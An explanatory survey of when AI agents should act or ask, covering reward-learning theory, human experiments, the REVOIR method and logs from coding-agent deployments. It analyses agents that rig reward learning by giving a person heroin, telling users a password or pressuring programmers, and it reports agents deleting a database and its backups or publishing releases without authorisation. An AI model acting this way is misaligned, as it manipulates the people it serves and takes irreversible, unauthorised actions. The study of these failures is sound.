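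Rohin Shah gave an example in which trying an action produces the evidence that justifies it. A designer wants an agent to consult people, so every reward function the agent can learn gives more reward for asking about an action than for taking it. The agent can ask someone whether they want heroin, or just give it to them. If it gives them the drug, it sees their ecstasy and learns a reward function that gives 5 for giving heroin and 7 for asking. Suppose that if it asks, the person refuses, and the agent learns a reward function that gives −1 for giving heroin and 1 for asking.

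Asking is worth 2 more than giving the drug under both functions. But an agent that can foresee what it will learn compares 5 for giving the drug with 1 for asking, so it gives the drug. Asking would be worth 7 under the function that values giving the drug at 5, but the agent can never get that 7 because it learns that function only if it doesn't ask.

A question can also produce the answer the agent wants. In *Rigging is a form of wireheading*, a bot has to let users in if they supply the right password, and it can message them to ask for it. The bot earns the most reward by telling every user the password and then letting them in.

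### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that act on a reward function while they are still learning it. In its main example, a child choosing between becoming a banker or a doctor asks a parent and treats the first answer as final.

The researchers modeled this as a small grid. Money lies one square north of the agent and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 if banking is the right career, and the stethoscope is worth 1 if medicine is. The agent loses 0.1 with each step. It gives the two careers equal weight until it asks.

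For comparison, a second agent aimed for whatever career the mother would name if asked. The researchers treated her answer as correct and scored both agents by it.

| What the agent knows at the start | What it does | Its reward | Reward of the comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Takes the money without asking | −0.1 | 0.9 |
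| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The agent gives up reward to walk to the mother and back, even though it can already predict that she will say "banker", because banking becomes certain only once she has said it. An agent that asked only to get information would never do this. When both parents will say "doctor", the agent avoids asking, because an answer would make doctoring certain. Without asking, it still gives banking a weight of one half and expects 4.9 from taking the money. If it asked, it could expect at most 0.7.

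### Riggable and influenceable learning

Let $h$ be the complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let $\rho$ be the learning process, which gives each reward function $R$ a probability once the history is complete. The agent chooses the policy π with the highest value of

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R(h) ,$$

where ξ is its prior over possible environments. The history appears twice: it determines how much reward the agent collects and which reward function counts. An agent can therefore raise its value by doing well under a given function or by bringing about a function that is easier to satisfy.

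A learning process is *unriggable* if the agent can't change the reward function it expects to learn on average. Formally,

$$\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

must be the same for every policy, from any point in the history onward. If it isn't, the process is *riggable*. When the child knows that the parents disagree, the process is riggable, because asking the mother leads to banking and asking the father leads to medicine.

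A process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines how probable each reward function is. There must be a rule η that assigns these probabilities in each environment μ, so that

$$P(R\mid h,\rho) = \sum_\mu P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi) .$$

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. This is true when the parents always agree, because asking either one reveals their shared view.

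If the parents answer independently, the process is unriggable, because each parent has a 50% chance of saying banker and the agent can't change the average by choosing whom to ask. But the process is still influenceable. If the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the answer depends on which parent the agent asks, so no fact about the environment settles which career is right.

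An agent can exploit this kind of process even though it can't shift the average. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can choose to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is 50% either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

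Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable learning process is also unriggable. With an unriggable process, the agent's best policy is never one that is certain to do worse than some other policy under every reward function the agent might learn. If the process is riggable, the reward functions can always be reassigned so that the agent chooses a policy that is certain to do worse in this way, and the heroin agent chooses one even without reassignment.

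The researchers also prove a partial converse. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process leads to the same behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the reward functions needed for this can be strange. For example, when the parents answer independently and both would say banker, the matching objective is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's.

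A procedure can be riggable even when it looks careful. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong imagines an AI that has to find out from two guards whether people prefer cake or death. One guard always lies and the other always tells the truth. Suppose the AI must work out which guard is truthful and then treat that guard's answer as final. If death is easier to provide and the truthful guard would probably say cake, the AI can avoid becoming sure which guard to trust. It could not rig the process this way if it had to ask a guard at random and accept the answer, though the answer might be wrong.

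### Fixing the learning process

In the first part of *Reward function learning*, Armstrong compares an uninfluenceable process to looking up what is right on a read-only list. Asking a programmer is more like using a list that the agent can also edit. Armstrong and colleagues propose a way to make the list read-only again. Suppose a designer tells an agent to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can then write the reward itself. If the designer instead tells it to maximise the reward that person would have written had the agent never been switched on, the agent gains nothing by writing its own.

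For heroin, the designer could tell the agent to follow what the person would have said if nobody had given them the drug. The same rule would work badly for Alice's early flights, because what she would have said before she had ever taken one would be a guess, and Rob would have to follow it whatever she learned on the trip.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process people can change while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. Designers would therefore have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking, and might have to give up some of the later corrections that make an assistant useful. Armstrong suggests in *Reward function learning* that a little rigging may be worth accepting in return for other benefits.

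An uninfluenceable learning process can still give an agent a bad objective. An agent that learns what an adult wants and does the opposite meets the definition, and so does one that obeys an infant who answers at random. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* gives the example of an agent whose objective is to make its teacher smile. The agent can't change this objective, but it has a strong reason to drug the teacher.

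### Does a correct prior remove the problem?

Shah argued that an optimal agent in an assistance game has no reason to rig its learning. The game fixes the objective at the start, and the agent maximises its expected reward under its prior. Its belief after any action, averaged over what it might observe, must therefore equal its belief beforehand.

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that someone wants heroin, in which case giving it to them is worth 5, and a 99% chance that they don't, in which case it is worth −100. The agent also knows that anyone who takes heroin will look ecstatic, whether or not they wanted it. Their ecstasy is therefore no evidence of whether they wanted it, and giving them the drug has an expected value of about −99.

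Shah blamed the rigging on splitting the agent into a part that estimates the objective and a part that acts, as in the system he contrasted with the pie-baking robot. The acting part can learn that people who have had heroin ask for more, and use this to distort the estimate. Shah's remedy is to optimise both parts together, so that both have the same information.

Armstrong agreed that there would be no rigging if the agent were learning about something it couldn't influence. But a designer may wrongly think the agent has no influence. An agent that starts with a 50% probability on each of two objectives, and then updates on what its programmer tells it, appears to follow Bayes' rule, but it could still pressure the programmer to name the easier objective.

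Armstrong also argued that an agent might force heroin on someone without rigging its learning process. Suppose it discovers that people refuse heroin when asked but seek it out once someone has given it to them. If the agent assumes that people know their objective and pursue it rationally, it needs an objective that explains both facts. They might want no heroin if the agent asks first, but want it if the agent gives it to them first. This objective never changes, and the easiest way to satisfy it may be to give them the drug without asking.

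More observations can't rule this out. As *Heroin model* explains, the theory that heroin changes what people want predicts the same behaviour as the theory that they always had this conditional objective. Someone who is given one sock and then looks for another follows the same pattern, and nobody would object to that. To tell these cases apart, the agent needs assumptions about which behaviour is irrational.

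Shah accepted that a bad prior could cause this behaviour and that assistance games fall far short of handling changes in people's preferences. He claimed only that an optimal agent wouldn't rig its learning relative to its own prior. That is a good reason to avoid the two-part design, but the designer still needs a correct prior. Armstrong thinks that the prior must also describe how people's behaviour differs from what they want, and that working this out is almost the whole problem.

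An agent that valued questions only for their information would have one less reason to manipulate people. In the discussion of *Reward function learning*, a commenter proposed that an agent should ask whichever question has the highest value of information. The agent would gain nothing from a question whose answer it could predict. Armstrong replied that the problem remains if the design treats a yes as an endorsement of the action, because the agent benefits from a yes even when it learns nothing.

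### Where acting and asking go wrong

If Alice has never taken an early flight, rewording the question won't give her the experience she needs to answer it. Trying one can, but it may also change her preferences before she has had a chance to refuse. Asking first gives her that chance, although the agent can still influence the answer it gets by how it words the question or whom it asks.

Rob can check for this before choosing a method by comparing the average conclusion it expects from each one. Suppose Rob thinks there is a 70% chance that Alice likes early flights. If her taste is fixed but she hasn't discovered it yet, Rob expects its estimate after a trial to average 70% too. If a month of early flights would get her used to them, Rob might expect an average of 90%, and the extra 20 percentage points would come from changing what she likes. Rob would also fail this check if it treated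 her first guess as final and she was likely to say no only because early flights were unfamiliar.

Rob can't use the check to work out which changes are acceptable. Armstrong gives the example of someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries but would come to love them after trying them a few times. Most people wouldn't mind if an assistant gently encouraged this person to try some, but they would object if it forced heroin on anyone. In both cases, the agent can predict that experience will make the person want something they didn't want before. Armstrong concludes that designers have to build their own judgement about the difference into the assumptions the agent uses to learn what people want.

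## What do AI agents and people do when they can either act or ask?

The models so far describe what an agent should do. To study what people and agents actually do, researchers have used paid participants, simulated users, and records of real work. Paid participants make their own choices but have little to lose. Simulated users let researchers repeat the same request under different rules, though they may not behave as people would. Records of real work show real consequences, but not what would have happened if the agent had asked.

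### How people respond to unclear requests

In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) gave 125 paid participants short scenarios. In one, the participant was a bartender whose customer asked what drinks there were. The participant could list every drink, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask which kind the customer wanted. The menu had either four or eight drinks, and the customer was either equally likely to want each kind or almost certain to want one of them. Each participant saw all four combinations.

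When the menu was long, the odds that participants asked were about five times as high if the customer might want either kind (95% interval: about 2 to 12). When the menu was short, uncertainty made no clear difference to how often they asked, but it made them more likely to list every drink, because listing four drinks takes little effort and is sure to include the right one.

The researchers explain this with *expected regret*, the average loss from acting now instead of with full information. It equals the value of a truthful answer that removes all uncertainty. In their model, a list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and a full list is worth 1 minus a penalty for its length. Fitting the model to participants' choices gives a penalty of 0.11 for a short menu and 0.32 for a long one. Guessing the likelier kind is wrong 17% of the time when uncertainty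 is low and 49% when it is high. If the bartender doesn't ask, the best answer is either the full list or the guess, whichever has the lower average loss.

| | Expected regret | Chance of asking in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Short menu, low uncertainty | 0.11 | 44% |
| Short menu, high uncertainty | 0.11 | 44% |
| Long menu, low uncertainty | 0.17 | 49% |
| Long menu, high uncertainty | 0.32 | 62% |

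In this model, the chance of asking passes 50% when expected regret exceeds 0.18, a threshold that works much like a penalty for each question. The model fitted the choices significantly better than versions that ignored either the uncertainty or the effort of a long answer. It did not explain why participants tended to pick whichever kind of drink the scenario had mentioned last.

A second experiment tested requests for action with 118 participants after two exclusions. In one scenario, a friend asks for a pot from "the cabinet" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. A mistake could be trivial, like opening the wrong cabinet, or serious, like breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to take each action or ask a question.

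Adding a second possible meaning raised the rating for asking by 20 points, but adding a third did not raise it further. The rating for acting right away fell by 26 points with the second meaning and by another 8 with the third. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that people first decide whether they know enough to act, and only then compare the possible actions.

The seriousness of a mistake mattered less, raising the rating for asking by 4.5 points and lowering the rating for acting by 6.6. A second possible meaning raised the rating for asking by 21 points when mistakes were serious and by 19 when they were trivial, and the margins of error overlap widely. Expected regret predicts a much larger difference between the two. Perhaps asking a friend which cabinet to open takes so little effort that people would do it even to avoid a trivial mistake. The experiments never varied the effort of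 asking, so they can't settle this. The participants also imagined the mistakes rather than making them.

### Questions and shots in a guessing game

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025), 42 people played 126 games based on Battleship in pairs. One player, the captain, searched an eight-by-eight grid for hidden ships. On each turn, the captain could either fire at a square or ask the partner, who saw the whole grid, a yes-or-no question. Captains had up to 40 shots and 15 questions. Accurate shooting earned bonuses, so participants could earn more by choosing well between acting and asking.

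A shot is a trial action because it may hit a ship and also shows what is in the square. The captain doesn't know where the ships are, but both players already know the objective, so the game tests how people choose between acting and asking but not how they learn what someone wants.

People asked about 8 of the 15 questions they were allowed per game, although they gained nothing by leaving the rest unused. Pairs that asked more questions hit the ships more accurately (a correlation of 0.68). This doesn't prove that the questions caused the difference, since better players may also ask more. Some captains asked several questions before their first shot, and others alternated between questions and shots. Their partners answered correctly 92.5% of the time.

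Grand and colleagues then had language models play as captain. GPT-5, a 2025 model, also asked about 8 questions and saved some for later in the game. Two weaker models, Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o, used nearly all 15 questions, and Llama-4-Scout tended to ask all of its questions at the start. Between 15% and 19% of the weaker models' questions could not yield any new information.

The researchers improved the weaker models by adding a program that kept track of where the ships might be. It picked the most informative of up to ten candidate questions and the square most likely to contain a ship. To decide whether to ask or shoot, it compared the chance of a hit now with 95% of the expected chance after an answer. If the best square had a 50% chance of a hit, and an answer would raise the best chance to 60% on average, the program would ask, because 0.95 × 60% is 57%. If an answer would raise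 it only to 52%, the program would shoot. This rule leaves out what the agent would learn from the shot itself.

Accuracy in the table ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found.

| Captain | Model alone | With the full program |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | Not tested |

Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people on the same boards, and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, which costs about 100 times as much to run. Better questions alone raised the weaker models' accuracy by less than 0.03, because those models couldn't use the answers to choose better shots.

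### Weighing a question against a correction

In Battleship, a partner speaks only when asked, but people who use an assistant can also object to what it has done. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, T. Duy Nguyen-Hien, Yee Whye Teh, Wee Sun Lee and Tan Zhi-Xuan present REVOIR, a program that takes this into account.

REVOIR first has a language model write several guesses at what the user wants. The model scores how well each guess fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. These weighted guesses are the agent's belief $b$. If $R(b)$ is the expected reward from its best available action, the value of acting is

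$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R(b) + \Pr(\text{correction})\,\mathbb{E}[R(b') - c_{\text{cor}}] ,$$

where $b'$ is the belief after a correction and $c_{\text{cor}}$ is the burden of giving one. REVOIR estimates the chance of a correction as 1 minus the weight of its best guess. If the action is final, the second term disappears.

To value a question, the program imagines that each guess in turn is true, predicts the user's answer and updates its belief. The value of asking is

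$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}_y[V_{\text{act}}(b_y)] - c ,$$

where $b_y$ is the belief after answer $y$ and $c$ is the query price. REVOIR asks its best candidate question if $V_{\text{ask}}$ is greater than $V_{\text{act}}$, and otherwise it acts.

Suppose Alice tells Rob to book her usual hotel in a city where she has stayed at two. Rob thinks there is a 60% chance that she means the first. The right hotel is worth 1, the wrong one is worth 0, and a question or a correction subtracts 0.1. If the booking is final, acting is worth 0.6 and asking is worth 0.9, so Rob should ask. If Alice can correct the booking, acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, so Rob should book without asking, because a correction burdens Alice only when he is wrong and a question burdens her every time. But if changing the booking also loses a fee of 0.2, acting is worth only 0.88 and Rob should ask.

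The researchers tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, which has several film and television versions. A second language model played the user and knew which version the question was about. In one setting the assistant's first answer ended the conversation, and in the other the simulated user could correct it. The table shows the results with Llama-3.1-8B, a small language model. The word budget is the number of words the user will read or write in a message before REVOIR counts a penalty.

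| Method | Questions, first answer final | Questions plus corrections, user can correct |
|---|---|---|
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, second-smallest budget | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| REVOIR, largest budget | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Seeking the most information, largest budget | 9.1 | 10.2 |
| Asking until confident | 3.9 | 11.9 |
| Ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 3.8 | 5.1 |

With this model, REVOIR needed less clarification in total when the user could correct it, at every word budget except the smallest. Every other method needed more, because the corrections outweighed any drop in the number of questions.

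The quality of the answers differed much less. On a scale from 0 to 1, REVOIR scored between 0.56 and 0.57 when users could correct it, and ordinary reasoning scored 0.57. When the first answer was final, REVOIR scored at most 0.55. A method that took a vote among 20 attempts scored 0.56 but processed more than three times as much text. Answering at once without clarification scored 0.49, and a model that had already seen the correct answer scored 0.62. With this small model, REVOIR's main advantage was that it asked less of the user. With two stronger models, it also gave better answers than ordinary reasoning.

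Extra reasoning did not help GPT-5.4-mini, a 2026 model, judge when to ask. The researchers ran it at five levels of reasoning effort. Above the low setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only slightly and not with every increase in effort. The researchers infer that the model used the extra reasoning to write a better answer based on its own interpretation of the request, without considering whether that interpretation was right.

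Another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, often avoided the choice by listing several possible answers. For the question about Santa, it gave the actors from four versions. At most reasoning settings, these direct answers scored higher than any method that involved the user, though the scoring did not penalize long answers. The bartenders who listed every drink had used the same strategy, but bartenders became less willing to list everything as the menu grew.

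### How realistic are the simulated users?

REVOIR's results with corrections depend on a simulated user who objects at the right times. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested the simulated user by showing conversations to members of their university and asking whether the last answer would have satisfied them. People agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, including 64 of the 71 where it accepted the answer but only 8 of the 18 where it rejected it.

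Real users might therefore correct REVOIR less often than the simulated ones did. Some of the missing corrections would be unnecessary, because people were satisfied with answers the simulated users rejected. But in six of the ten cases where only the simulated user objected, the answer looked fine but conflicted with what the user was supposed to have meant. A real user might not notice such a mistake, and then the assistant would not learn from it.

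The researchers also made the simulated user reply carelessly 20% of the time, for example by telling the assistant to use its best guess. REVOIR did not account for careless replies, but it still did about as well as the alternatives or better.

A second test involved cooking in a simulated household. The user had hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served before food. The assistant could ask questions, but REVOIR had to ask them all before it settled on a plan, and nobody corrected it afterward.

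| Assistant | Preferences satisfied |
|---|---|
| REVOIR with examples, users in the examples | 58.8% |
| REVOIR with examples, new users | 56.0% |
| REVOIR without examples, the same first group of users | 51.5% |
| REVOIR without examples, new users | 49.5% |
| Model trained to ask clarifying questions | About 44% |

REVOIR with examples asked about a fifth as many questions as the trained model, and satisfied about 6 percentage points more of users' preferences than an assistant that always asked. Even without examples, it satisfied roughly as many preferences as that assistant with one eleventh of the questions. The researchers set a very low penalty for each question, so REVOIR stopped asking mainly because it estimated that further answers would improve the plan very little. About half of its lead over the trained model came from seeing other users' preferences in the examples.

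REVOIR evaluates the effect of one question and one possible correction, but not longer sequences. An agent using it can therefore stop asking when two answers together would have been useful, as with Rob and the new hotel that needed two good reports. The program also can't yet freely alternate between asking questions and taking actions that are not final.

Current agents may not gain much from alternating between asking and acting. *SWE-Clar* (2026) compares coding agents that had to finish asking before they wrote any code with agents that could keep asking as they worked. For one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when it asked first and 7 only when it could keep asking. For the other, the numbers were 29 and 3. An ideal agent would do at least as well when it could keep asking, because it could still choose to ask everything first. These agents seem to have trouble fitting late answers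 into code they have already written.

AI agents also have difficulty deciding whether to ask at all. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding methods that leave the decision to the language model often miss necessary questions. Another method asks whenever several draft programs behave differently, which leads to many unnecessary questions.

### How often deployed agents ask

Most of the evidence from real use comes from coding agents, because many people use them and they log their actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user for approval before each action, but users can turn this off.

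New users let the agent run without approval in about 20% of sessions, and after 750 sessions they did so in more than 40%. As they gained experience, they also interrupted the agent more often, from 5% of turns to about 9%. A turn is the work between a user's message and the point where the agent stops. Experienced users thus rely less on approving proposals and more on watching the agent and correcting it.

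Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11% were to get approval. About a third were requests for test results, diagnostic information or access, which reveal little about what the user wants. Anthropic used Claude to classify the stops and cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

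Records from outside the company show less asking. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%. In about 46% of prompts, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported that something had failed.

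Baumann and colleagues were surprised that the agent asked so much less than Anthropic had reported. The two definitions of a question may differ. The published example of a question in their data comes from a tool that presents the user with set options, so their count may leave out questions that the agent wrote as ordinary text. Their users also differed from Anthropic's. They were early adopters working on public code, and about 16% of the sessions came from the company that makes the logging tool. The data did not include sessions in which the user abandoned the agent's work entirely.

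In both sets of records, developers often correct agents after the agents have acted. One downside is that some work is discarded. In sessions where the agent contributed code, about 59% of the code it produced ended up in the developers' saved versions. Some of the rest may have been useful as a draft, and the data don't show how much of the discarded work the agent could have avoided by asking a question.

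Users also often stepped in before the agent changed anything. Claude Code can present a plan to the user before it starts coding. Presenting a plan made up 0.1% of all the agents' recorded actions but 14.7% of the last actions before an interruption. A plan gives users something concrete to object to while changing course is still easy.

### Would a question have helped?

A correction doesn't always mean the agent should have asked. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 20,574 real sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier release of SWE-chat. They used a language model to classify the 16,118 episodes they found in which a developer visibly objected to what an agent had done.

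| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent did not follow a clear instruction | 36.5% |
| The instruction was unclear or incomplete | 15.4% |
| The agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.1% |
| The agent went beyond the request | 9.5% |
| The records did not show the cause | 26.9% |

Asking the user would have helped most in the second group. In one case, a developer asked for long content to be split into pages, and the agent instead made it load continuously as the reader scrolled. In the first and largest group, users had already said what they wanted, and some had even told the agent to stop asking for confirmation, but it kept asking. In the third group, reading more of the project might have worked better than asking. Such reading would resemble the search for missing facts in the shared-attention model of Wang and colleagues.

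Tang and colleagues found that in 90.5% of the episodes the only harm was extra effort or damaged trust, and that 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent had done something the developer hadn't authorised, such as publishing a release without confirmation or deleting unsaved work. If each of the 11 were about 1,500 times as harmful as the average other episode, together they would do as much harm as all the rest.

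These shares are approximate. The language model's labels matched those of human experts on the cause in 72% of a sample and on the severity of the damage in 64%. The study also misses problems that developers fixed without telling the agent.

Most developers probably would not want an agent that asked before every step. In the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), developers said they mainly stepped in when an agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction. Fewer stepped in just because it was about to change files. Among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted it to check with them when instructions were ambiguous. Among those who had stopped an agent from making changes beyond the request, 59% wanted it to check before departing from the original plan. These are stated preferences, which might change once developers had to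 answer such questions repeatedly.

Agents may also ask little because users have already made many of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten agent actions. An agent that asked about every decision on how to do the work would be asking users to make decisions they mostly leave to it.

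### When there is no time to correct

Learning from corrections works only if someone can object before the harm is permanent. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor deleted a company's database in nine seconds and then apologised (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*). It also deleted the backups. The company was PocketOS, and the agent was working on a routine task (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*).

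A user would have had nine seconds to notice and interrupt the agent. In REVOIR's terms, a correction could no longer recover the reward, so the agent should have treated the action as final. Someone could probably have answered a request for approval in less than a minute. Asking would have been worthwhile even if there had been only a small chance that the company wanted to keep its data.

A rule that agents must ask before irreversible actions might add few questions. In its study of autonomy, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible. Sending an email to a customer is one example. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If the same share applied there, the agent would ask about one extra question every three sessions. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from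 different products and Claude classified the actions.

Such a rule depends on the agent knowing what its actions will do. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, links that make one folder's contents appear inside another. An agent that deletes what looks like a temporary folder can erase the original files through such a link. An agent that doesn't realise this may be sure what the user wants and see no reason to ask.
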